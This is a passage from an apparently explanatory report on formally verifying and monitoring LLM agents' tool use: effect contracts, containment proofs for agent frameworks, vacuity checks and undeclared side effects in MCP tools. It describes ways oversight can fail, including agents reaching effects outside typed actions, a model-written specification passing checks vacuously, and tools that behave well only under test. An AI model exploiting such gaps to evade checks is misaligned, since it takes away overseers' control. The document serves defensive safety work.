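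Whoever designs the vocabulary also has to decide which arguments each effect records. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget, and when the agent cancels the trip it can't get the money back for the flight. Expressing the budget rule requires an effect that records the price, such as Book(item, price) rather than Book(item). Also recording whether the booking is refundable would let a rule require the agent to leave non-refundable bookings until last.

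In the drafts example, Send(recipient) leaves out what the email contains. One of the 12 old drafts might be a letter about somebody's pay, and the whole team would then learn about it from the summary. Recording the text as an argument wouldn't help much, because the language model writes it only after the verifier has approved the plan. It would be better to record which files the text came from, as in Send(recipient, sources), and to forbid confidential sources. But then `list` has to report which files are confidential.

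### EffectWorld's four types

Even a small vocabulary of effects can support useful rules. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) presents EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop for training and testing small language models. Each tool has one of four declared effect types, and each type implies a rule for how the model should behave.

| Type | Meaning | Rule |
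|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes a result from its arguments alone | don't call it for a value you already have |
| Read | looks at the state without changing it | don't repeat it unless something has been written in between |
| Write | makes a change that one can correct later | first read the state you are about to change |
| Destructive | deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

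Kovalenko and Redchych classify tools by the consequences of using them. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because it can't be undone once the recipients have read it. Tools also declare whether they are idempotent and which resources they read and write. For instance, a tool that updates a calendar event declares that it reads and writes the event with the given identifier.

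EffectWorld's verifier replays the agent's recorded calls on a fresh copy of the simulated world. It counts three kinds of safety violation: a destructive call that the user didn't confirm, a repeated non-idempotent write, and a write to something the agent hasn't read first. Unnecessary reads count against efficiency instead. The verifier also fails any task in which the agent changed something outside the task's goal. That test works because the benchmark defines the goal in advance, which real users rarely do. Since a replay covers one recorded run, a pass doesn't show that the same agent would act safely from a different starting state.

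The types don't distinguish deleting a draft from emailing a stranger or paying for an order. In the drafts example, both `delete` and `send` would count as destructive, so the agent would have to propose the deletions and the email, then wait for approval. If the user agreed, the run would pass regardless of who owned the files or received the email. The user would have to make those distinctions, and may not know about the colleague's laptop either.

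On EffectWorld's harder test set, fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-4B reduced safety violations from 0.15 to 0.003 per task. But when two events had identical titles, the fine-tuned model deleted the wrong one in 12 of 29 cases (41%). The verifier accepts a confirmation even when the agent has proposed to act on the wrong thing, so a model can score almost perfectly on the safety rules and still often delete the wrong event.

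### Adding a Replicate effect

The drafts vocabulary could also be finer. Suppose we add Replicate(path, device), which extends the earlier DeleteCopy to any change that also takes effect on a synchronised device. The contract of `delete` then declares a Replicate for every device that synchronises the folder, and the policy gains a third clause, which requires that the user own the device d for every Replicate(p, d).

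As with DeleteCopy, the verifier then rejects the original plan and every other plan that deletes a file from the folder, because no tool reports which devices synchronise it. The designers therefore add a tool, `devices(folder)`, that returns each synchronised device and its owner. The agent can then submit this plan:

```
files = list("/drafts")
synced = devices("/drafts")
if every d in synced has d.owner == user:
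    delete the old drafts and mail the summary, as before
else:
    stop
```

This plan verifies, but the proof takes more work. The original plan had four calls and two clauses, so there were eight call-clause pairs to check. The new plan has five calls and three clauses, which makes 15 pairs. Most are trivial, because most contracts declare no effect that the clause mentions. The hard pair is `delete` with the new clause. It requires an argument about every device on a list of unknown length, and that list must still be accurate at the last deletion, which relies on the frame assumption again. People also have to reread all five contracts with the new term in mind.

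The other drawback is that the agent leaves some work undone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users ask for this clean-up in 100 shared folders. A colleague synchronises ten of them, and in two of those ten still needs a file the agent would delete.

| Design | Folders cleared | Folders where a colleague loses a needed file | Folders left alone needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Replicate effect | 100 | 2 | 0 |
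| Replicate, but no `devices` tool | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Replicate and `devices` | 90 | 0 | 8 |

The eight needless refusals occur because Replicate records that a copy exists, but not whether anyone needs it. A finer effect could make that distinction only if some tool could report which files people need. Replicate makes one more of the 40 hazards expressible, and the new clause forbids it, so the ceiling rises from 52.5% to 55%. Whether that increase is worth eight needless refusals depends on how bad it is to lose a file.

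### Verifying the framework instead of the plan

Designers can also limit what the agent can do. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove properties of an agent framework, the program that receives the language model's output and carries out the actions. They assume nothing about the AI. They model it as a procedure with no body that may return any value of the type Action, a fixed list of the kinds of action the framework accepts. This standard program verification technique is called *havoc*. The proof covers competent, broken and hostile AIs, because each can only emit a sequence of actions.

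In each step, the framework starts in state s and the AI emits an action a. The framework then produces a boundary event e, which is the model's record of an effect on the outside world, and moves to a new state s′. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the step. If the framework rejects the action, e records no effect.

The theorem relates a short abstract model of the framework, M, to a concrete model, I, that is closer to the code. It has two premises.

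1. Every step of M obeys M's policy, whatever actions arrive.
2. I *refines* M. Their starting states match, and for every step that I can take from a matched state, M has a step with the same action, a related event and a matching new state. Whenever M's step obeys M's policy, the corresponding step of I obeys I's policy.

These premises imply that every step of I obeys I's policy, for every possible sequence of actions. For any run of I, we can build a run of M alongside it using the same actions. By the first premise, each step of M's run obeys the policy, and by the second, so does the corresponding step of I. Moon and Varshney checked this proof in Dafny, the program verifier that Soteria also uses.

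Going from I to the running system requires a further premise, which Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*: every external effect available to the agent goes through the typed actions and appears in the model as an event. The theorem doesn't prove this premise. If the agent can reach the network through an ordinary Python call, or exploit a bug in the operating system, the guarantee doesn't cover what it does that way. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, a restricted environment for the whole process, to limit the damage from such routes.

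Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent as a graph of steps. Its interface has four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside a workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. When they fed the Python version a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

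The guarantee is stronger than a plan-level proof in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the agent following a plan. But it is only as detailed as the recorded events. The tool rule checks whether each recorded call uses an allowed tool. If `delete` is allowed, the agent can delete all nine of the colleagues' files without breaking the rule. The read rule requires the path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If the rule only compares characters and nothing resolves the `..` first, `/drafts/../salaries.txt` passes, although it refers to a file outside `/drafts`.

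Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee is stronger when the action interface is narrower, and that a general shell command would remove most of it. Suppose the drafts agent had `run(command)` instead of `delete(path)`. If the contract declares that `run` may have any effect, no plan that uses it can satisfy the deletion rule. If the contract declares only Run(command), the deletion rule never applies, because no Delete appears in the record. To apply the rule, the verifier would have to determine what an arbitrary command does, including any script it starts. A narrow action avoids this problem because the framework, not the language model, decides what code runs.

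Whether a small model makes an agent safer depends on what the model limits. A short list of *actions* restricts the agent, but a short list of *effects* restricts only the verifier's description of what those actions do, and leaves the agent as free as before. PocketFlow's four actions help to the extent that the agent has no other way to act. They don't protect the colleague's laptop, because the agent can affect it through a permitted deletion. Narrow actions also rule out some jobs. For example, a coding agent that can't run arbitrary programs can't do much of what people want from it.

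### Silent abstention

Writing the models and proofs for a framework is slow, so Moon and Varshney had language models do it. The language model that writes the safety property is normally given the interface and a template but not the framework's code, because it might otherwise state what the code already does as the requirement. For comparison, they also ran the process with the code visible.

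Before the final verification, each specification has to pass three quality gates.

- Resolution: the files parse and type-check within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: someone who replaces the proof's main invariant with a trivial one and empties its lemmas should find that verification fails. If it still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
- Discrimination: a language model plants a plausible error in the proof file, and verification should again fail.

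One of the two test agents answered questions from documents and was supposed to read only those on an approved list. The template had no field for documents, only one for tool calls and one for allowed tools. When the language model couldn't see the code, it used the tool-call field for documents, so the tool rule in effect checked documents against the approved list. This works, though a reader of the certificate has to know that "tool" means "document".

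With the code visible, the language model noticed that the field didn't fit and left it alone. The tool rule was:

$$\forall j < |\mathit{calls}| : \; \mathit{calls}[j] \in \mathit{allowed}$$

Nothing ever added an entry to *calls*, so the list was empty in every state the agent could reach. Any statement about every member of an empty list is true, whatever documents the agent reads. Dafny therefore accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three gates. Moon and Varshney call this *silent abstention*, although the language model did leave a comment in the code noting that this agent had no tool-allowlist check. Automatic tests don't check comments.

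The gates missed the problem because they alter the part of the proof that shows the framework moves correctly from step to step. That part was sound, and breaking it made verification fail, as it should. No gate tested whether each safety clause ever had anything to apply to, and Moon and Varshney propose adding such a test. They found the problem in one of only two agents, so we can't tell how common it is.

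The same thing could easily happen in the drafts example. Since none of the four tools declares a Write, every plan would satisfy the clause "for every Write(p), the file p lies in `/drafts`". A clause-by-clause review like Soteria's would find a formula for the rule and check no further. If three of the 21 hazards counted as forbidden are covered only by clauses like this, the true ceiling is 18 out of 40, or 45%.

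### Vacuity and mutation checks

Hardware designers have long known that a statement can be true because it applies to nothing. For example, a chip that never issues a request vacuously satisfies the typical requirement that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites an earlier report by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that each such pass points to a real problem. The 20% figure can't be assumed to hold for agent policies, but it suggests that the mistake is easy to make.

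One test for vacuity is to replace the requirement with the claim that its precondition never occurs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls this an antecedent-failure mutation. For the chip, the new claim is "there is never a request", and if it holds, the original requirement was vacuous. For the document agent, the claim would be "there is never a recorded tool call", and checking it would have exposed the empty list. Under the broader definition in Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, a requirement is vacuous if it can be strengthened without making it fail.

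Some vacuous results are harmless, and Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users dismiss some of them as meaningless. For an agent, the result "this plan never writes a file" is reassuring if the plan avoids writing but worrying if no contract declares a Write, and checking one plan can't distinguish these cases. A better check is whether *any* plan built from the available tools could produce a Write in the model. If none could, a person has to find out whether the tools really can't write or a contract is missing an effect. Many agent systems use shell commands and test suites as their checks instead of formulas, and according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), no automatic vacuity test exists for those checks.

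Mutation checks introduce an error on purpose to test whether verification fails. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) does this for Dafny programs by changing the code. If the altered program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. *IronSpec* mutates the specification instead, and also uses sanity checks and proofs that work like test cases. Its developers found ten specification bugs in six real systems that others had already verified.

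The drafts plan shows what mutation can find.

| Change to the plan | Still verifies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the owner test | No | The deletion rule requires that the user own the file |
| Delete each file before reading it | No | `read` requires that the file exist |
| Drop the age test | Yes | No clause mentions age |
| Mail the full texts instead of a summary | Yes | Send records only the recipient |

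Without the age test, the agent deletes all 31 of the user's files, including 19 that are at most 90 days old, and the plan still verifies. A new clause would fix that, since `list` already reports ages. No clause can catch the last change, because the vocabulary describes sending a message only as Send(recipient), which leaves out the text. Some changes that still verify are harmless, such as going through the files in reverse order, so somebody has to review them and decide which ones matter.

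Mutating the plan will never reveal the laptop. One can also mutate the contracts, for example by making `delete` remove a second file, and check that the proof fails, but every such change uses terms already in the vocabulary. These checks can show that a clause is empty or a policy too weak, and sometimes that an effect should record another argument, but they can't identify a kind of effect that appears nowhere in the plan, the contracts or the policy.

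### Starting from losses

People usually build a vocabulary of effects by listing what each tool does, but they can instead start with the losses they want to prevent. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which engineers use for aircraft and autonomous vehicles, starts this way. Analysts name the losses, then the hazards that could lead to them, then the *unsafe control actions* that could create those hazards, and finally the constraints that would prevent those actions. They examine how the parts of a system interact, because accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers intended.

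*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to agents with MCP tools. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, update them and send email. A user adds an appointment that clashes with a work meeting, for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though every call works correctly.

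The analysts first identify the people affected, here the user and the other attendees. They then ask what each person values and define losses accordingly, such as a leak of private information for the user or a late notification for the attendees. Next, they look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements. Doshi and colleagues turn these requirements into formal specifications. Under one, event details are private from people who aren't attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Another requires the agent to send each attendee one email after every update.

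The privacy specification needs a confidentiality label on data, which the three tools don't supply. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose requiring MCP tools to declare three labels in place of the optional hints: what the tool can do, how confidential its data are, and how far one can trust its output. With these labels, a program outside the agent can block private data from reaching an external recipient and ask the user about unclear cases instead of every call. They tested the idea in Alloy, which searches every execution of a model up to a size limit. Alloy found a leak without the rules and none with them. The test covered only a small hand-built model, and they have yet to build the enforcement program. They also restrict the method to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything.

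In the drafts example, the people affected include colleagues, who value access to their work and could lose it. The agent might cause this loss by deleting a colleague's file, a file that a colleague's laptop mirrors, or a draft that belongs to the user but that a colleague is still editing. The policy covers only the first case. Catching the second requires modelling Replicate, and catching the third requires something like a record of recent editors. Going through the four tools one by one would probably not have revealed either requirement, because devices and editors don't appear in any of them.

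STPA also has a checklist of four types of unsafe control action. An action can cause harm when the agent fails to take it, takes it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The drafts agent might delete the files and never send the summary, delete a file that somebody needs, delete a file before reading it, or stop after five of the 12 deletions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports using the checklist on an AI tool that itself performs safety analyses. The hazards identified included a language-model call that nobody logs and a report emailed while validation errors are still open.

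The method's results depend on who applies it. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists subjectivity as one of its main weaknesses, because experts' opinions can lead to inconsistent or biased results. Analysts who ask how a colleague could lose work will consider the laptop only if one of them knows that people synchronise the folder, or thinks to ask them.

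## Effects that tools have but do not declare

Even with the right vocabulary and policy, a proof can miss a violation if a tool's contract leaves out something the tool does. Suppose that `send`, in the drafts example, delivers the email and then reports the recipient's address to an analytics service. If Send(recipient) covers every message that leaves the system, the report is a second Send. The mail rule allows only one, and only to the team. But the contract of `send` lists only the first, so the verifier proves that the plan obeys the mail rule even though the plan breaks it every time it runs.

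For a call to a tool $t$ with arguments $x$ in a state $s$ of the world, let $A_t(x,s)$ be the effects that the call really has, counting only those that the vocabulary can express. Let $D_t(x)$ be the effects that the contract declares. The contract is complete if:

$$A_t(x,s) \subseteq D_t(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } s$$

An undeclared effect is any effect in A that is not in D. Here A contains Send(team) and Send(analytics), while D contains only Send(team). A single undeclared effect makes the contract incomplete, even if it occurs only for certain arguments or on certain days.

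A contract may declare effects that the tool never has, and a proof based on it still holds for any rule that only forbids things. Both rules in the drafts policy are of this kind, because if a set of effects obeys them, so does every subset. However, the extra declared effects make the verifier reject some safe plans. The proof may not hold in practice for a rule that requires something to happen, such as "the team receives a summary". If `send` returned a confirmation but delivered nothing, the plan would break that rule despite the proof, even though the tool had no undeclared effects.

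### How often descriptions and code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python and compared the tools' descriptions with their code. Of the 17,030 tools that had a description, 1,907 (11.2%) were inconsistent with it. These tools belonged to 775 servers, or 35% of the total. The paper's headline rate of 9.93% is lower because it is a share of all 19,200 tools, including the 2,170 without a description.

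In their definition, a tool is inconsistent if its functions differ from the described ones, or if its real effects are not a subset of the disclosed ones. They put 75.2% of the cases in the first group, most often because the description promised something that the code couldn't do. The other 24.8% were undeclared side effects. There are three kinds, which they illustrate with a tool that supposedly just searches local files by name:

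- Resource overuse: the tool first builds an index of the whole disk.
- State change: the tool makes the search folder writable by every user of the machine.
- Data leakage: the tool uploads the search query to a remote server.

Some of the real cases are serious. One tool was supposed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another should only have echoed a message but added a secret key to its reply. A third was described as asking the user before submitting an order to a trading exchange, but it submitted the order without asking. In a milder case, a tool that returned the text of a document also left intermediate files on the disk.

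The 24.8% probably understates the problem for a verifier. Shi and colleagues counted each case only under its main type, although some belong to both groups. Some functional mismatches are also undeclared effects in the sense used here. For example, their categories of mismatch include a tool that searches the cloud as well as the local disk, and one that deletes a file when it should search for it.

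Their detector, DCIChecker, starts from the function behind each tool and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists calls to sensitive functions, such as those that open network connections or delete files. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then compares the tool's description with the code twice, first looking for consistency and then for inconsistency. If the two answers differ, a third prompt decides. On 400 real tools checked by hand, the consistency prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent tools. The inconsistency prompt found all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged were consistent.

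### Rechecking the detector's recall

Shi and colleagues report a recall of 97.46%, but this overstates the share of inconsistent tools that the detector would find in the full collection. The figure comes from those 400 hand-checked tools, where the detector found 192 of 197 inconsistent ones. The detector had flagged half of the 400, compared with only 11% of the full collection. Misses occur among unflagged tools, so the sample gives misses much too little weight. Scaling each half up to its real size can correct this.

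| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Tools checked by hand | 200 | 200 |
| Inconsistent among those checked | 192 (96%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Estimated inconsistent in the collection | 1,831 | 378 |

That makes about 2,209 inconsistent tools, or 13% of the 17,030. The detector found 1,831 of them, so its recall is about 83%.

This estimate is rough, because the 378 misses are extrapolated from five tools. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 200 is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which puts the recall between 68% and 94% and the share of inconsistent tools between 11.5% and 16%. The 96% precision doesn't need correcting, although the people who checked the sample also wrote the study.

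There are other reasons not to read the figures as a rate for all tools. Python accounts for nearly 40% of working MCP servers, and servers in other languages may differ. Shi and colleagues ran none of the tools, so they couldn't observe effects that depend on a server's settings or on what a remote service does. The detector also doesn't follow calls into external packages. If `send` used a package to report its recipients, the language model would be given the call but not the code that transmits the data.

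The descriptions are also ordinary prose, so a tool may log data even if its description doesn't mention logging. Under the frame assumption, however, a contract that doesn't mention logging means that the tool doesn't log. The study therefore measures how often someone who wrote a contract from the description alone would get it wrong, not how often formal contracts are false. That is still relevant, because Soteria's language model drafts its contracts partly from the tools' documentation.

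A tool's declaration can be false even when it is written in a formal field. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Neither Side Confirms* that the MCP specification requires clients to treat the yes-or-no hints about a tool as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. They paired a sample of destructive tools, such as those that can delete data or send messages, with applications that could call them. In 5.4% of the pairs, the tool's hints marked it as read-only or non-destructive and its server did not request confirmation of the call. The share rose to at least 10.6% when they included tools that their automatic search had missed.

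Many hints also look like defaults that nobody thought about. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov took a census of the hints on 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. For 52.8% of the tools, the provider had marked the tool read-only but also filled in the destructive hint, which has no meaning on a read-only tool. Excluding one dominant publisher, the share was 26%. They didn't call any of the tools, so the census can't show how many hints are false.

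### The chance of meeting one in a plan

Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of Shi and colleagues' 1,907 cases, which is about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those with a description. If a plan uses ten different tools, and each independently has a 2.8% chance of an undeclared side effect, the chance that at least one tool has one is:

$$1-(1-0.028)^{10} \approx 0.25$$

If we use the corrected 13% instead of 11.2% and keep the same mix of types, the chance is about 28%. The chance depends on the number of tools, not the number of calls. The drafts plan makes 26 calls but uses only four tools, so its chance is about 11%.

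The tools are not independent, though. Just 183 servers, 8.3% of the total, account for 60% of the inconsistent tools. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on the same server share templates and their developers' habits. We can check the clustering against the totals. Servers with descriptions have 8.3 described tools on average. If every server had that many and inconsistency struck at random, about 63% of these servers would have at least one inconsistent tool, but only 38% do. (Servers differ in size, which explains part of the gap.)

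This matters because a plan often takes several tools from one server. The median server in Trofimov and Novikov's census had 11, so all ten could come from the same place. Let q be the share of a server's tools that have undeclared side effects, which varies from server to server. For ten tools picked at random from one server, the chance that all of them are clean is the average of $(1-q)^{10}$ over servers. That function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality:

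$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^{10}\right] \;\ge\; \left(1-\mathbb{E}[q]\right)^{10}$$

Clustering therefore makes a plan more likely to have no undeclared side effects at all, and the 25% estimate is too high for a plan that uses a single server. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine servers in ten have no undeclared side effects and that 28% of the tools on the tenth have them. The average is still 2.8%, but the chance that a one-server plan uses at least one such tool falls to about 10%. The plans that do use such tools use nearly three on average. Anyone who finds one undeclared effect should therefore check the server's other tools carefully before trusting it.

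The 25% is also based on the assumption that people pick tools at random from this collection, but a few popular tools probably get most of the use. An undeclared effect also doesn't always break the policy. A leftover file on the disk would not violate either rule in the drafts example.

### Inferring effects from code

Since prose is unreliable, one remedy is to derive the effects from the tool's code. *Effect inference* computes a set Â of effects that the code might have, and deliberately errs on the side of including too many. If the analysis is *sound*, meaning that it never misses an effect, then:

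$$A \subseteq \hat{A} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{A} \subseteq D \quad\text{together imply}\quad A \subseteq D$$

The standard technique, abstract interpretation, runs the program on summaries of values, such as "some path under `/drafts`", rather than the values themselves. When the analysis reaches something it can't summarise, such as a program that builds new code from text and runs it, it must treat every effect as possible.

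*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) combines this with runtime checks. In its example, which is close to the altered `send`, a tool that writes files also sends usage statistics over the network, and its description omits this. An analyser searches for calls to library functions with known effects and produces a *synopsis*, a short list of the effects each input can lead to. For this tool, the synopsis lists writes to the file system and the network. If the user is working on confidential code and the policy forbids network writes, the agent's client program refuses the call before the tool runs.

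Inference alone is too coarse for most policies because it can't determine a path that the agent chooses at runtime. A policy that allows writing only inside the workspace would therefore block every tool that takes a path. Adam and colleagues ask tool developers to wrap each effect in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path or internet domain against a policy sent with the call. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every effect and that nothing in the code can alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox.

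Stopping the altered `send` requires this second part. An email tool has to use the network anyway, so its synopsis would list "network write" with or without the analytics report. A sandbox that allows connections only to the mail server would block the report. Neither part would help if the mail provider passed on the recipients from its own computers, because that code isn't in the tool.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype by replaying recorded sessions of three scenarios, each with an acceptable and a harmful version. The combined method allowed all three acceptable versions and blocked all three harmful ones. Inference alone also blocked the harmful versions but refused one of the acceptable ones. The designers chose all six cases themselves, and for one they added the hidden statistics to an existing tool, so the results show that the idea can work but not how often it would.

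The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make effects comparatively easy to trace. Adam and colleagues expect sound analysis to be much harder for Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers use. Their analysis also cannot follow what happens when a tool starts a shell command, queries a database or calls a web service, so it has to assume the worst case there. The client also needs evidence that the server is running the analysed code. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies the running program.

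### Verification levels for agent skills

A related proposal concerns *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that a language model loads for a particular kind of job. Each skill would come with a manifest, a signed file that lists the capabilities the skill may use, such as reading files under a given path or connecting to a given host. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) adds a field that records how well anyone has checked this list.

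| Level | Evidence that the skill stays within its manifest | Irreversible calls that need no human approval |
|---|---|---|
| UNVERIFIED | none | none |
| DECLARED | an authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches for it | those in the manifest |
| TESTED | the skill has also passed adversarial tests | those in the manifest |
| FORMAL | a tool has also produced a machine-checkable proof | those in the manifest |

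The default level is, sensibly, UNVERIFIED. A signature on the file isn't enough to raise that level, because it shows who endorsed the skill, not what the skill does. But the agent gets nearly all of its extra freedom at DECLARED, after one reviewer vouches for the skill. TESTED and FORMAL rest on better evidence but don't change which calls skip approval.

When Metere wrote that paper, FORMAL was only an aspiration. A sequel that appeared eight days later, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), sets out how a skill could qualify for it. A static analyser computes the effects of the skill's scripts and checks that the manifest covers them. The program that carries out the language model's tool calls rejects any call whose capability is not in the manifest. Then a solver searches all sessions up to a fixed length for a change to the world that the log doesn't record.

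In the worked example, a skill fetches web pages from one site and summarises them. Its manifest declares two capabilities, network access to the site and reading from a cache folder. The analyser finds that the script also writes to the cache. The operator can then change the script or declare the write, and here declares it. Effect inference is meant to catch errors like this one, where nobody lied and the write was probably harmless, but the manifest was wrong.

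The proof is weaker than the label FORMAL suggests. The theorem about scripts assumes a sound analyser, but the code that Metere released uses regular expressions, which match patterns in a program's text. A pattern written to match `requests.get` can miss the same function when a script imports it under another name. The example also covers sessions of 100 calls using a solver called Z3, while the released code by default tries every sequence. With three declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, a session of 100 calls has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to try.

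The definition of success has problems too. It counts every capability that the language model requests, including those the system refuses. Since no gate can stop a language model from making requests, the theorem is plausible only if the definition counts just the effects that occur. The definition also compares kinds of capability but not their arguments. If `send` declares network access for the mail server, a connection to the analytics service passes as the same capability, unless the checker also compares hosts, as the worked example does.

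Metere lists further gaps, such as confidential information in the agent's ordinary messages, changes other people make between the check and the action, and someone pressuring an operator into approving a call. The method comes from a single author and runs in his own company's framework, so independent tests would be welcome.

### Comparing the state before and after

One can also skip the code and look at what changed. For the TESTED level, Metere takes a snapshot of a chosen set of objects, runs the agent, takes another snapshot, and compares the differences with the log of approved and executed irreversible calls. Both sides are reduced to pairs of operation and target. The run passes if:

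$$\text{observed changes} = \text{logged changes}$$

If `delete` also removes a file with a colleague's comments, as in the earlier example, the folder loses 13 files but the log lists only 12 deletions, so the two don't match. The file is gone by then, but the first snapshot can help restore it. The same method works for tools whose code nobody can inspect.

The comparison covers only the chosen objects. In the drafts example, these would have to include the outbox. Otherwise the logged email would have no matching change, and a correct run would fail. The analytics report changes neither the folder nor the outbox, so the run passes. Metere acknowledges that the check misses data that an agent reads and silently transmits. It also misses wrong content written to the right place. When other people use the same folder, their changes get mixed with the agent's, so a colleague who saves a new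 draft during the run would trigger a false alarm.

In 27,000 simulated runs, the check raised no false alarms and missed no faults. The faults were a change outside the log, a false log entry, an approved call that did nothing, and a call that hit the wrong target. Each is by definition a mismatch between the log and the files, so the perfect score shows that the program compares the two correctly. The simulation didn't measure how many real undeclared effects leave a trace in the chosen objects.

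Checking what a tool returns is easier still, but it can't detect an effect that leaves the result unchanged. Soteria's monitor checks results after every call, and it would catch the echo tool with the secret key if the contract required the reply to match the message. It would miss the altered `send`, which returns the same confirmation as the unaltered version, and the PDF converter, which returns the right text after uploading the file.

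The next table shows how the three remedies handle the undeclared effects in the drafts example. The comparison column assumes snapshots of the folder and the outbox.

| Undeclared effect | Inference from the tool's code | Before-and-after comparison | Check of returned results |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete` removes a second file | caught if the analysis is sound | caught | missed |
| `send` reports recipients to an analytics service | caught if the analysis distinguishes hosts | missed | missed |
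| the mail provider reports recipients itself | missed | missed | missed |
| `read` changes the file's permissions | caught if the analysis is sound | caught if the snapshot includes permissions | missed |

Monitoring the network would catch the analytics report if the tool's own computer sends it. For the mail provider's report, somebody would need access to the provider's systems or a promise from the provider.

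### What 300 clean runs can show

Testing gives a number, which makes it tempting to quote. Suppose a tester runs a tool 300 times and observes no undeclared effect. If the effect occurs in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. For p = 1%:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If a tool had undeclared effects in 1% or more of its runs, the chance of seeing 300 clean runs in a row would be less than 5%. After 300 clean runs, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. In general, n clean runs support a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. For a tool called 1,000 times a month, a 1% rate would still mean about ten undeclared effects a month.

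The bound applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. Three hundred deletions of the same small file on the same afternoon are closer to one test than to 300. They would not show whether the tool behaves differently with large files, at the end of the month or on a customer's account. A dishonest developer can also write a tool that detects tests and behaves well only during them. The result stops applying when the developer changes the tool, so Metere ties the TESTED level to the exact version that passed.

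The calculation also applies only to the state that the tester observed. If the tester watches only the `/drafts` folder and the outbox while the altered `send` reports every recipient to the analytics service, all 300 runs will look clean. The calculation will then put the rate of undeclared effects at 1% or less, when it is really 100%.

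## Undeclared and shared resources

Suppose the service behind the drafts example allows each account 25 requests an hour, for files and mail together. The plan makes 26 requests: one `list`, 12 `read` calls, 12 `delete` calls and one `send`. The service rejects the `send` after the drafts have been deleted, so the team never gets its summary. The agent still obeys both policy rules, because it deleted only the user's files and sent no more than one email. But a proof that the team receives a summary would be wrong, even if every contract listed every change its tool makes to files and mailboxes.

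An effect is something that a call does. A *resource* is something that the call needs, uses up or occupies in order to do it, such as storage, money, a request quota, a credential, a network connection, a lock or other people's attention. The boundary isn't sharp, since one could add an effect Consume(quota, n) to the vocabulary. The practical difference is in how they add up. If two plans each leave colleagues' files alone, running both leaves them alone too. If two plans each stay within a spending limit, running both may exceed it. (The mail rule has this weakness as well, because two agents that each send at most one email can send two.)

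A missing resource can invalidate a proof in several ways, and one resource can have more than one of these properties.

| Property | What goes wrong | In the drafts example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed | a later step finds too little left | the deletions use up the requests that `send` needs |
| Shared | other people's use interferes with the plan | a colleague has a draft open, and its lock blocks `delete` |
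| Reachable under two names | a change under one name also happens under the other | the server also shows `/drafts` as `/team/old` |
| Available without being granted | a mistake can reach further than anyone intended | the tools log in with an administrator's password |

Shi and colleagues found this kind of consumption in MCP tools that overuse resources, for example by indexing a whole disk to find one file. People's attention is easy to forget because no server measures it. If 30 people each spend two minutes on the summary, the email takes up an hour of work.

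Using a credential neither changes it nor uses it up, so its use won't appear in a list of changes. The proof is the same whichever credential the agent uses, but the choice matters when another premise is false. If `list` reports the wrong owner and the agent tries to delete a colleague's file, the server will refuse a request made with the user's own password but carry out one made with the administrator's.

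### Footprints and the frame rule

The *footprint* of an operation is everything it touches. Around 2000, John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed *separation logic*, which describes precisely what one can conclude from a footprint.

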